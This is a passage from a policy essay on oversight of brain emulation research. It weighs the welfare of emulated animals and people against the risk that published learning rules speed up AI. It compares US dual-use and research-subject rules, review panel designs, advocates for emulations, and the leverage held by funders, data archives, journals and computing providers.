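A single committee could consider both risks, but only if it judged them separately. The 2024 policy's committees existed to keep people from misusing results or releasing a dangerous pathogen. Reviewing capabilities spillover fits the purpose of preventing misuse fairly well, because the harm comes from what someone else later does with a finding. An emulation's suffering would happen during the experiment, and it would be just as bad if nobody published the results. Some safeguards against one risk also make the other worse.

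### Misuse and harm to a subject

The US government's 2024 definition of DURC mentions animals only as possible victims of misused results, alongside people and crops. Other rules protect the animals used in the research.

Dual-use review is an imperfect model even for AI spillover. Reviewers of toxin research can ask how much skill a criminal would need to use the results. But an AI developer who uses a published learning rule breaks no law and probably thinks the result is good for the world, so reviewers would have to decide whether ordinary, well-meant use is dangerous.

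Different committees protect research subjects. Institutional review boards (IRBs) review studies on people, and animal care and use committees review studies on animals. The federal rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations requires an IRB to find that researchers have minimized the risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Under the same rule, IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. An IRB reviewing an emulation would therefore have to ignore most spillover, so US rules already separate the welfare and spillover questions that an emulation review would combine.

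SACHRP, the committee that advises the health department on human research, takes a broader view of what an IRB can do. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, it recommends that IRBs also look for risks to living people who are not subjects but whom a study may expose to harm. It accepts that "mission creep" is a legitimate concern but denies that this justifies ignoring such people. A committee can evidently consider a second kind of harm. But the family of a volunteer given a live vaccine is much closer to the experiment than someone harmed by a more capable AI system ten years later.

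Neither kind of subject committee clearly covers an emulation. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a similar gap for simulations of people. A clinic can simulate how patients will respond to treatment, or an employer can simulate which staff will burn out, without anyone formally taking part in research. The paper recommends review in proportion to the risk. That review is meant to protect the people being modeled, so reviewers of emulation research would also have to ask whether the model itself could suffer.

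Universities already divide oversight by type of harm. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy from August, calls biosafety committees, IRBs and animal committees the "three foundational pillars" of institutional oversight. A study that infects mice with an engineered virus typically needs one approval for the safety of people and another for the treatment of the mice.

### Where the safeguards conflict

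Secrecy limits spillover but makes mistreatment harder to detect. Under the 2026 policy published by ASPR, a risk mitigation plan may include strict cybersecurity, restricted access to laboratories, limits on transferring technology, and warnings to journal publishers before researchers submit a paper. Institutions must also protect sensitive information that their committees see, for example through non-disclosure agreements. These measures would help keep a learning rule away from AI developers, but they would also keep outsiders from finding out how a laboratory treats its emulations. The ITPRB's annual public report must leave out confidential business information, and a company could claim that almost any detail of an emulation is confidential.

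Secrecy can also increase suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory needs 300 faulty runs to find settings at which a mouse model's pain circuits behave normally. Other laboratories can start from those settings if the first one publishes them. If the settings stay secret and four laboratories each have to find them, there will be 1,200 faulty runs.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) considered openness in light of a different danger, that emulation would destabilize world politics. They concluded that open technology would be safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but might be more dangerous if computers are inescapably insecure. They tentatively preferred openness. Their argument does not settle whether openness is safer when the concern is AI spillover, because a published learning rule is available to everyone,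 however secure the original computer is.

Welfare and AI spillover concerns also conflict over how detailed a model should be. A team could keep the brain's learning algorithm and leave out most of its cells, chemicals and pain circuits. By Sandberg's principle of analogy, the resulting model would have a weaker claim to protection because it would be less like an animal, but it would isolate the algorithm that AI developers want.

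The opposite approach is to copy a brain without trying to understand it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which sets out the partial-emulation argument, discusses a "copy only" project that would extract no general algorithms and would disband without sharing anything if it failed. Such a project would give AI developers little to use, but it would copy the pain circuits along with everything else, and the team might not know which ones they were. The essay rejects the idea as impractical because the team would need partial models to test its work, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. Real projects will probably fall between these extremes, where making a model more abstract tends to reduce welfare risk but increase spillover.

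Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. A welfare reviewer would object that scanning early means more emulations and less knowledge of what might hurt them.

Even monitoring for distress could cause spillover. To detect distress, a committee would want the team to record activity in the emulation's circuits for pain, fear and learning. An AI developer could use the same recordings to work out how the emulation learns, so the recordings would need protection.

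Security measures could be a form of mistreatment for a human emulation. Bradley and Saad count constant surveillance and confinement among the wrongs a company does to Emma, their fictional emulation, in the name of safety. A laboratory might use the same measures to prevent leaks, for example by forbidding an emulated person who knew how the emulation worked from talking to anyone outside.

### Where the safeguards agree

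Limits on copying help with both welfare and spillover risks, because they leave fewer emulations that could suffer or leak. Secure storage also helps with both, because a thief would have a model to develop further and an emulation that no committee could protect. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, warns that someone could illegally copy an emulation without its noticing, and suggests encryption or tamper-resistant hardware as a partial defense. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* also mentions bootleg copies of digital minds.

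Keeping a model's connections fixed can also reduce both the welfare risk, because it rules out lasting fear, and the risk of AI spillover, because the software does not need a learning rule. A committee could require fixed connections whenever the scientific question does not involve learning.

### One total or two limits?

A committee could add the welfare and AI spillover risks into one score or set a separate limit for each. For example, reviewers might score each risk from 0 to 10. Under the first method, a total of 12 or more would send the project to an independent panel. Under the second, a score of 7 or more on either risk would do so. These numbers are invented.

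| Project | Welfare risk | Spillover | Total | Panel if the total is 12 or more? | Panel if either score is 7 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller test on a mouse emulation | 9 | 1 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Learning rule from human cortex | 1 | 8 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Songbird model that learns to sing | 6 | 6 | 12 | Yes | No |

The total understates the severe welfare risk in the painkiller test because the project offers AI developers almost nothing. Lowering the limit to 9 would flag all three projects, but it would also flag a project with moderate scores of 5 and 4. A project with a welfare score of 8 and no spillover still would not be flagged.

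To combine the welfare and AI spillover risks into one total, a committee needs an exchange rate between them, and nobody has a defensible one. The committee would have to say how many hours of a mouse's pain are as bad as bringing powerful AI forward by a day. Giving welfare more weight would not solve this problem, because the committee would still have to justify the rate.

Adding the scores together also rewards the wrong safeguards. Suppose a project scores 8 for welfare and 5 for spillover, and its total of 13 means it needs the panel's approval. The team then promises to keep the model secret, which cuts the spillover score to 2 and the total to 10. The project no longer needs approval, although the emulation would suffer as much as before and outsiders would find it harder to check on it.

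Existing rules mostly don't let strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. An IRB cannot approve a study that exposes subjects to needless risks, however important the knowledge, because the federal rule makes minimizing risk a separate condition for approval. A Category 2 project under the 2024 policy had to meet all seven of the panel's criteria, so excellent science could not make up for an unsafe laboratory.

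Separate limits can also miss a project like the songbird model, which poses two fairly serious risks but stays under both limits. Two such risks may deserve more attention than one, especially when the safeguards against them conflict. The committee could catch these projects by also escalating any that score 5 or more on both risks. The scores would still be rough judgments, useful for deciding which projects need a closer look but not which ones to approve.

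### Separate panels with one application

A third arrangement would give each risk its own panel but have researchers submit a single application to a shared office. The office would send it to one panel, both or neither. If both panels reviewed a project, both would have to approve it.

A single application to both panels matters because researchers have an incentive to describe the same model differently to each. They might tell a welfare panel that it is too abstract to suffer, and a spillover panel that it is too closely tied to mouse biology to be useful in AI. Both claims could be true, but panels that read the same description could at least notice the tension.

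The main disadvantages of two panels are that they need more members from a very small field and that a project might have to wait for the slower one. The panels could also impose incompatible conditions, such as one requiring the team to publish its failed runs and the other forbidding it. They would need a way to meet and settle these conflicts.

### Who should sit on the panels?

The committees that review pathogen research would not have the right members. The 2026 policy does not require the ITPRB to include experts in neuroscience, animal behavior or machine learning, though the panel may add experts in other fields.

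A welfare panel would need people who build brain models, people who study pain in animals, and philosophers who disagree about consciousness. The panel's conclusions would be predictable if its members all thought that the right computation is enough for sentience, or all thought that ordinary computers can't be conscious. A spillover panel would need experts in machine learning, the neuroscience of learning, and information security.

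The machine-learning experts best able to recognize a valuable learning rule often work for companies that could use it, so the review itself could cause spillover. The 2024 policy's conflict-of-interest rule for IREs might not have stopped an employee of an AI company from reviewing a university's work. An emulation review would need a stricter rule that also excluded people whose employers could profit from the findings. A non-disclosure agreement would help, but reviewers cannot forget an idea when they return to their own research. It would be safer for one independent specialist to test the learning rule and show the panel only the results.

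Conflicts of interest would be different in welfare review. The field is so small that the neuroscientists who understand a project are likely to be the team's collaborators or competitors. They may also want to run similar experiments, which would give them a reason to keep the standards low. It would help to include members from outside the field and to keep the funder from choosing the panel, since a funder that likes a project has a reason to want it approved.

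### Who speaks for the emulation?

An emulated animal cannot tell a committee that it is being harmed, and an emulated person might not be able to either. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights but be unable to express their wishes.

Bradley and Saad argue that asking a human emulation for consent would not be enough. The developers would have to begin shaping its mind before it could consent. If they needed to deceive it during testing, its consent could not be informed. Its mind would also change so much during this process that agreement at one stage would not guarantee agreement at the next.

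Federal rules on research with children offer a better model. Under the eCFR, the IRB must require an advocate for each child in certain studies that involve wards of the state, in addition to the child's guardian. According to University of Michigan guidance, the advocate must have suitable experience and agree to act in the child's best interest throughout the study. The advocate must have no connection with the research, the investigators or the guardian organization, except as advocate or IRB member. One advocate may represent several children.

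An emulation is like a ward, except that the same laboratory may be both its guardian and its experimenter. One advocate could represent all the copies in a project, with access to the running logs and the right to ask for a halt. The advocate would need some training in neuroscience, because a mouse emulation's interests are much harder to recognize than a child's.

Bradley and Saad discuss a weaker version, in which a company appoints an AI welfare officer to defend an emulation's interests. They think such representation may well be necessary but is far from sufficient, because a company cannot ensure that the wider legal and political system represents the emulation too. The officer would also depend on the company for a salary, so the independence rule for children's advocates is worth copying.

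The right to appeal should extend beyond researchers. The 2024 policy let investigators appeal but did not require a way for anyone to challenge a decision that work was out of scope. For emulations, the advocate should be able to appeal against an approval, and the team could save the model and stop it during the appeal. For spillover, a panel member could have the same right on behalf of the public but would have to appeal before publication.

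### Chomanski's case for competing institutions

Bartlomiej Chomanski doubts that a central body would protect emulations well. His argument begins with an emulation's vulnerability to whoever controls its computer. In the definition he adopts, someone is vulnerable to another person if they need something to flourish and can get it only from that person, who is free to withhold it.

Chomanski illustrates the problem with a man called Balthasar. A genie offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a child, but the child will carry an indestructible device that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions give people like Balthasar good reasons not to abuse their power.

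The people who run those institutions, Chomanski continues, are no better than Balthasar. They may be selfish or simply ignorant. He cites studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from child protection investigations, and reviews that found no workable way to measure whether IRBs protect anyone. He also points out that the Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most. (This example is weaker than it looks, because the separate Public Health Service policy on laboratory animals covers all vertebrates.)

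Chomanski would rather let institutions compete. Emulated people who earned money could pay firms to protect them and switch firms if the service was poor. The firms would have a financial reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each would be a potential customer. They might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes.

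He concedes that this would probably not work for animal emulations, which cannot sign contracts or easily communicate their choices. That is a serious limitation, because any accurate emulations built in the next decade are likely to be of flies, fish or mice. He suggests letting other people sue on behalf of these emulations and keep part of the damages. He acknowledges that the people suing would profit from abuse, though liability insurers might help limit this. He also worries that jurisdictions might attract laboratories by narrowing their definition of abuse, and isn't sure how to prevent it.

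Even for emulated people, competition protects only customers who can leave. An emulation could leave only if whoever controlled its computer allowed it to, so the scheme assumes the freedom it is supposed to provide. A developer might also train an emulation not to want protection.

Spillover, which Chomanski's argument does not try to address, makes the scheme look even worse. Moving an emulation to another firm's computers means copying it, so each move risks a leak. The protection firms have little reason to consider the people whom faster AI might harm, because those people are not their customers. And if jurisdictions compete, the most permissive one could release a learning rule to the world.

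His criticism of central bodies is still a good reason not to make one committee solely responsible for noticing abuse. It does not show that competing firms would do better, because nobody has tried them.

### The best arrangement

These arguments favor reviewing the most dangerous projects with two separate panels that share one application, and the rest with a single committee that sets a separate limit for each risk. Few universities could find enough experts for two committees, and most of the projects they review would raise only one serious risk. Few projects would reach the highest tier, and the stakes there would justify a second panel.

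The advocate should report to the welfare panel but not sit on it, so that nobody both argues for the emulation and judges its case. The panel could also apply Chomanski's point about monopolies by letting approved animal welfare groups inspect laboratories' records in confidence and bring complaints. This would provide some outside scrutiny without making the model public.

In the painkiller project, for instance, the welfare panel might want the team to publish its failed runs so that nobody repeats them. If the emulation could learn, the spillover panel might object that the files would show how. The panels could agree that the team should publish the settings that made the pain circuits behave normally and keep the recordings of learning in a secure archive for approved laboratories. If no conditions satisfied both panels, the project would not go ahead.

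## Whom would such a review bind?

The two panels could stop the painkiller project only if the team had to obey them. US dual-use policy works mainly through conditions on federal money, so it has little power over a company or charity that takes none. Private donors and investors now pay for much of the most ambitious work related to emulation. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 policy would cover an emulation even if the government paid for it.

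### Privately funded work under the two policies

The 2024 policy bound federal agencies and, through the terms of their grants and contracts, the scientists they funded. Under section 5.4, agencies with the legal authority to do so were also to require the US institutions they funded to attest that they reviewed their privately funded Category 1 and Category 2 research. Each institution's own committee would review these projects, and the institution would report each year how many it had overseen. Where an agency had this authority, a university could not have avoided review just by using a donor's money.

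Section 6.3 covered institutions that received no federal money for life sciences research. The government "strongly encouraged" them to adopt similar procedures if their research carried identifiable risks, but set no penalty for those that did not. It also promised to consider other ways of promoting oversight.

The 2026 policy, published by ASPR, requires more information about private work but less review of it. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research, whoever pays, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main federal funder each year. But the ban applies only to federal funding. For privately funded work, the policy encourages but does not require institutions to assess the risks and prepare to stop DGOF research. A university could apparently report a donor-funded DGOF experiment and let it continue, although the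 policy also requires procedures for "addressing" such research, which might mean stopping it.

The policy again only strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to comply. Ignoring it may count against them if they later seek federal grants or contracts, but that won't matter to a company that never expects to apply. The policy says in a footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all DGOF research by US entities. A group of federal agencies is to explore laws and regulations for privately funded work. A binding rule for every US emulation project would presumably need legislation too.

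### Why emulation falls outside both

Both policies concern biological agents, such as microbes and toxins, and a model of a mouse's brain is not one. The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee computational research, regardless of who funded it, but only when it involved models that could directly enable someone to design a PEPP or a new biological agent or toxin. The 2026 policy generally does not prohibit purely computational research.

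Emulation projects could still come under the 2026 policy for reasons unrelated to emulation. The policy generally permits computational work, but one exception concerns foreign entities, so a federal agency could not fund an emulation project in China, though it could fund the same project in California. Brain mapping could also involve a biological agent. NIH lists a project that traces brain circuits with a genetically "barcoded" rabies virus. Its investigators would have to consider whether their changes made the virus dangerous, but would have no reason to consider what anyone might later do with the map.

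The White House's planned group on biology and AI could reasonably take an interest in emulation. But its only task is to monitor developments, so it could not refuse a project.

### Who pays?

US government money mostly supports mapping. The largest program is NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for studying the brain. NIH's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* shows that its budget fell from $680 million in fiscal year 2023 to $321 million in 2025. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS and CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) gives $429 million for 2026, including $195 million from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law whose funding ends that year. The Transmitter reported that 150 organizations had asked Congress to provide $468 million for the next year. If Congress did not replace the Cures Act money, the budget would fall by about 45%, and the government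 would have fewer grants it could attach conditions to.

Only a small part of that budget goes to work close to emulation. NIH expected the first 11 grants in BRAIN CONNECTS, its program for mapping neural connections, to cost $150 million over five years. The National Science Foundation is giving the University of Vermont $19 million for brain mapping under Davi Bock (Flavin, 2026, *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory*). Bock's lab took the 21 million images behind the FlyWire map. He told The Transmitter that he now wants to image smaller samples for researchers who lack the equipment (*Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026).

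In Britain, Wellcome pays for both mapping and recording. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 award for which the laboratory requested £15.2 million, mainly to buy a faster type of electron microscope. The applicants cited better AI as one motive. ESRF's *Alexandra Pacureanu gets Wellcome Discovery Award* (2025) describes a second grant, of £3.9 million, which will help scientists link the activity of neurons to their connections in the part of the mouse brain that processes smell.

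Private US funders are spending much more, though mostly on learning how brains work rather than on copying one. Astera's ten-year neuroscience program, worth more than $600 million, will pay for recording from living brains, stimulating them and modeling what they do. Flourish, which raised $500 million for brain-inspired AI, plans its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, according to SiliconANGLE. Stanford's "digital twin" project also relies on private donors, including the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, but Stanford would not disclose the amount, The Transmitter reports. The project will scan about 100 people for 14,000 hours in total, but the scans cannot resolve single neurons, so the result would not be an emulation.

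Eon Systems does aim to build emulations, but with far less money. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, announced a first funding round of $3.5 million led by Protocol Labs, a technology company. According to the announcement, Eon aims to produce a complete mouse emulation within two years. Schons expects the first convincing one to cost about $1 billion, nearly 300 times the amount of that funding round.

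Focused research organizations fall between charities and companies. They are nonprofit startups that take on large engineering projects. E11 Bio's *Focused Research Organization* says they create public goods from which industry cannot immediately profit. E11, launched in 2022, was one of the first. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* puts the typical budget of such an organization at $50–100 million over five to seven years.

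| Source of money | Main stages | Rough amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (BRAIN CONNECTS) | Mapping | $30 million |
| National Science Foundation (Vermont) | Mapping | $4 million |
| Wellcome (both awards) | Mapping, some recording | $5 million |
| Astera | Recording and modeling | $60 million |
| Flourish's investors | Mapping and AI models | $100 million |
| Eon's investors | Mapping, recording and running models | $2 million |

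These annual amounts are illustrative. They are based on spreading the Vermont, Wellcome and Flourish money over five years and Eon's over two, with an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

### How far would a federal rule reach?

On these figures, the US government provides about 17% of the money. Without Astera and Flourish, which mainly want to learn the brain's principles, the government's share rises to 83%. Including E11, assuming a typical budget for its kind of organization, would lower that to between 56% and 71%. The true share is probably lower still, because the table leaves out Janelia, Google Research and the Allen Institute, whose contributions are hard to estimate.

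The stage of research that federal grants pay for matters more than their share of total funding. Reviewers would have a say over many wiring maps through those grants, but an emulation could suffer only when someone runs it, and running one may be cheap. Schons estimates that the simplest mouse model would need about 20 graphics processors. Djbinder's memo on emulation and AI implies a price of roughly $2 an hour for each, or $40 an hour in total. Once the necessary data existed, a startup could afford thousands of hours without a grant.

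A rule that covered whole institutions would cover more research than one limited to federally funded projects. Stanford receives NIH grants, so a rule like section 5.4 could require it to review its donor-funded project too. Such a rule would also cover experiments a university funded with its own money, which was the gap in the Boston University case. It would not cover Eon or Flourish unless they took federal money.

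A US rule tied to federal grants would also not cover most work abroad. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* names four groups that co-led the male fly connectome: two in Cambridge, England, Janelia, which a private charity runs, and Google Research. The rule might not have covered this connectome, the largest brain map yet made, unless one of the groups also had federal funding for it.

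Even where the government has leverage, it may not want to use it to keep brain research from advancing AI. A research roadmap from the NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025) includes a ten-year plan for "NeuroAI", in which findings about the brain would help people build more brain-like AI. The roadmap includes a commitment to address ethics, including fairness and privacy, but transferring ideas to AI is one of its goals. If an NIH program had asked for a learning rule, its program officer could hardly reject one because it was useful to AI developers.

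### Philanthropies and investors

Private funders could set conditions of their own. The arrangements below are illustrations of how they might do so, not existing rules.

The closest substitute for a federal rule would be a standard clause in every philanthropic grant. Wellcome, Astera and others would agree not to fund a project on the review list until the relevant panel had approved it. They would pay in installments and withhold the next one if the team skipped a checkpoint. This would suit focused research organizations, which already work toward milestones. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), everyone in the world who works specifically on brain emulation could fit in one workshop room, so funders would probably also hear about a team that looked for money elsewhere.

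But each funder could refuse only its own money. A rejected team could approach a donor who had not signed, and the panels might then lose track of the project. The clause would therefore need the support of the largest funders, and they might accept only half of it. Nothing in Astera's plans, for example, conflicts with limits on an emulation's suffering, but Astera wants its neuroscientists and AI researchers to work in a "tight iterative loop", so it intends the spillover between the two fields that the other half would limit.

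Investors could put a similar condition in the contract when they buy shares. The lead investor has the most influence before the company has the money. Protocol Labs could have required Eon to get an outside welfare review before running any mouse emulation, and a seat on the board would have helped it enforce the requirement. But if Protocol Labs had refused to invest, Eon would have needed to find only $3.5 million elsewhere, which one wealthy supporter could provide.

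Investors are even less likely than philanthropies to restrict spillover. Untapped Ventures lists faster AI development among the benefits of Eon's work. Flourish's investors, who include Alphabet's venture arm, are paying for AI derived from the brain, so a condition against spillover would forbid the product they are funding. Investors have more reason to accept welfare conditions, since a scandal over suffering animals, even virtual ones, could reduce the value of their shares.

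### Connectome data

For animals larger than a fly, controlling access to data is probably the best alternative way to bind researchers, because a good brain map is so hard to replace. Whoever holds a mouse connectome could require users to sign an agreement. It might require the welfare panel's approval before they ran a model with working pain circuits or shared the data with anyone who had not signed. Neuroscientists who only wanted to study the wiring could sign in a few minutes. This would be much less drastic than keeping the map secret.

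The institution or archive that held the data could turn a project down. A rejected team would have to make its own map, and Schons thinks the first mouse connectome might take about five years and $100 million. That would stop most startups. But he expects later mouse connectomes to cost only tens of millions, because laboratories will already own the microscopes. Facilities like Bock's will also give more researchers access to mapping, so data holders would lose leverage over time. Bock's facility could ask its users to accept the same agreement, although small samples would rarely need review.

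The agreements would have to be in place before release, since nobody can recall data that others have copied. The fly connectomes are already public, and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, hosts E11's images of part of a mouse's hippocampus at no cost to users. Future archives could be easier to control. The BRAIN Initiative's archives hold nearly 12 petabytes in nine repositories, and its roadmap calls for one system to verify users across all of them. NIH wants this system to make data easier to use, but it could also record who had signed an agreement.

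An agreement also depends on people keeping their word. A company that broke the agreement could lose access to future data or face a lawsuit, but the archive would first have to find out, and a laboratory running a private copy on 20 processors would be hard to detect.

### Journals and computing providers

Journal editors could refuse to publish emulation research without proof of review. The 2026 policy similarly advises journals to consider stricter review of manuscripts that describe potential DGOF research on pathogens. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions in a cover letter. Academic scientists need publications, so many would seek approval early.

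For welfare, though, a journal's refusal to publish would come too late, because the emulation would already have run. For spillover, the refusal would come before the journal published the paper, but the researchers might still post it online. Some groups don't need journals. Eon announced its fly on its own website, and Astera plans to share its neuroscience research exclusively outside traditional journals. Journal checks would therefore bind university scientists most tightly, and a federal rule would already reach them.

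Computing providers could refuse to run an emulation that lacked approval, but only the largest projects would need a provider. A team turned away by a cloud company could buy the 20 processors needed for a simple mouse model. But Schons estimates that even a simple human emulation would need about 20,000 processors, which few companies can supply. A customer would have to negotiate for that much capacity, and the provider could ask what it was for and whether a panel had approved it.

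The provider might also be the developer. Google helped to map the male fly and has its own data centers, so it could run a large emulation without asking another company. A refusal by every US provider would not stop a project abroad, such as Fudan University's human-scale simulation in China.
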